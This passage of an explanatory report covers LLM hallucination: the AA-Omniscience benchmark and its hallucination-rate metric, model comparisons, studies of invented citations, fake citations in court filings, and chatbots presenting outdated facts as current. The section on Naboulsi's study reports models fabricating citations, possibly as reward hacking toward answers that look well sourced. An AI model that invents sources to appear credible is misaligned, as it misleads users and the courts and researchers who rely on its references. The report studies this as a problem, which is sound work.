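The case for step grading is stronger for long answers, which TruthRL did not test because it used short questions. In the earlier example of a biography with 30 claims, scoring each claim separately could reward the model for leaving out a doubtful birthday and keeping the rest, whereas a large penalty for any false claim in the biography might teach it to write nothing.

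### Error rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* launched in November 2025 with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health and other fields. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention earns 0. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a right one, and the best scored only slightly above zero.

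The benchmark's most quoted figure is its hallucination rate, which has an unusual definition:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model answered wrongly when it should have held back. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or skipped, so it differs from the share of all questions answered wrongly. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that gets 10 right and 9 wrong and skips 81 has a rate of 10%.

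In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test without the questions that had become too easy to separate the models. Most models score lower on it because it is harder. The company had published a tenth of the original questions, which developers could have used in training. But across 86 models, scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that training on them inflated the results.

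Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version of the benchmark. The benchmark's page rounds the rate to 4% at the model's medium setting. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the model had not yet been released and that it answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If it got exactly 45 out of 100 right, 4.2% of the other 55 is about 2.3 wrong answers. If it got more right, it would have given fewer wrong answers.

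Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score. At its maximum setting, it answers 79% of the questions correctly and scores 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100. The table compares the two models and shows their scores recalculated with the larger penalties that Kalai and colleagues' formula gives for stricter targets, assuming that partial answers earn nothing.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 45 are right |
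|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 45 |
| Wrong | about 12 | 2.3 |
| Partial or not attempted | about 9 | 52.7 |
| Hallucination rate | about 57% | 4.2% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 67 | 43 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | 43 | 38 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) | −29 | 24 |

Claude's hallucination rate is more than ten times Gemini's, but it also answers far more questions correctly. Someone who can easily check the answers would probably prefer Claude, while someone for whom a false answer would be very harmful would prefer Gemini. Claude might also have abstained more if its instructions had included a penalty of 9, so the last row doesn't show how cautious it could be.

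A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate at 8%. A model that small can't have stored many of the answers, so it presumably declines most of the questions.

Models have still improved substantially since the benchmark's launch. In November 2025, the lowest hallucination rate was 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both), and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates more than three times as high. The best net score has risen from just above zero to 67 on a harder set of questions. Models still give some false answers. The best ones can now either answer most of these questions correctly or avoid nearly all false answers, but none has yet done both. The benchmark measures knowledge stored in the model, so rates may differ for models that can search the web.

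### Invented references

Made-up citations were one of the main reasons for doubting process supervision in 2023, and the newest models produce far fewer of them. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, looked for every work it cited, and found that 55% of the citations were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the best current models invent almost no citations, or none.

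Some models still invent references, however. Queen and Zou count a finding as "expired" when their trend line falls to a fifth or less of the original effect, even if the effect remains strong in individual models. If they measured invented references by the share of citations that were fake, the threshold would be 11%, so the label by itself doesn't mean that the problem has gone. They also found that hallucinations in niche subjects and invented names of software packages had become less common but had not disappeared.

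*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports very different results from tests of open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The 900 questions covered US case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third asked for well-known works, a third for real but obscure ones, and a third for works that do not exist, so that any citation would be fake. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in versions with further training.

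When Naboulsi changed only the prompt, asking for citations increased fabrication in the further-trained models but not in the original base models. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect. The models almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it.

One possible explanation is that training rewards answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model to judge only the visible features of citations, not whether the cited works existed. It preferred the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. But Naboulsi had predicted from this explanation that fabrication would increase most where it was most tempting, and it did not. The models may just have been following the instruction to cite something. The language model that checked the citations also sometimes failed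 to find real works, so some of the fabrication rates are probably too high.

The two studies are compatible. Queen and Zou's best results come from much newer commercial models. A request for a literature review also lets a model choose works it knows well, whereas a third of Naboulsi's questions had no correct reference. The newest models may rarely invent citations for a general review but still invent them when a user insists on a source for an obscure claim.

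*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It conservatively estimates that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. These were spread thinly across many papers, and journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them.

AI-fabricated citations are also a problem in courts. According to Voss, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US cases involving them by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after filing briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

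These numbers are consistent with the Stanford study because they count mistakes rather than measure how often a model makes them. If people used models ten times as much while the error rate fell to a fifth, the number of fake citations would still double. Many people also use older or cheaper models, and a judge may not read a brief until months after it was written. Both counts end before the newest models came into wide use, so later counts are needed to show whether better models have reduced the harm.

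The decline also doesn't show that step grading works. AA-Omniscience and the Stanford study compare finished models that differ in size, data and training, so we can't tell from either one what caused the decline. Larger models store more facts, search supplies some of the missing ones, and rewards like TruthRL's can sharply reduce false answers without grading any steps. Showing that step grading caused the decline would require a controlled comparison like the one between copies B and C.

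### Answers that used to be true

Training a model to abstain works only if the model has some sign that it might be wrong. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found a type of error for which that sign is often missing. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and closely analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. Some were simple and factual, and others concerned contested subjects, such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

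Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims about the most sensitive subjects. But the chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and several described a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases, answers to the same question changed from one day to another.

A model that learned an old benefit rate from thousands of web pages would probably be confident enough to give that figure even at a target of 0.9, and a step grader trained on the same pages would accept it. To catch the mistake, the model or the grader would have to look up the current rate.
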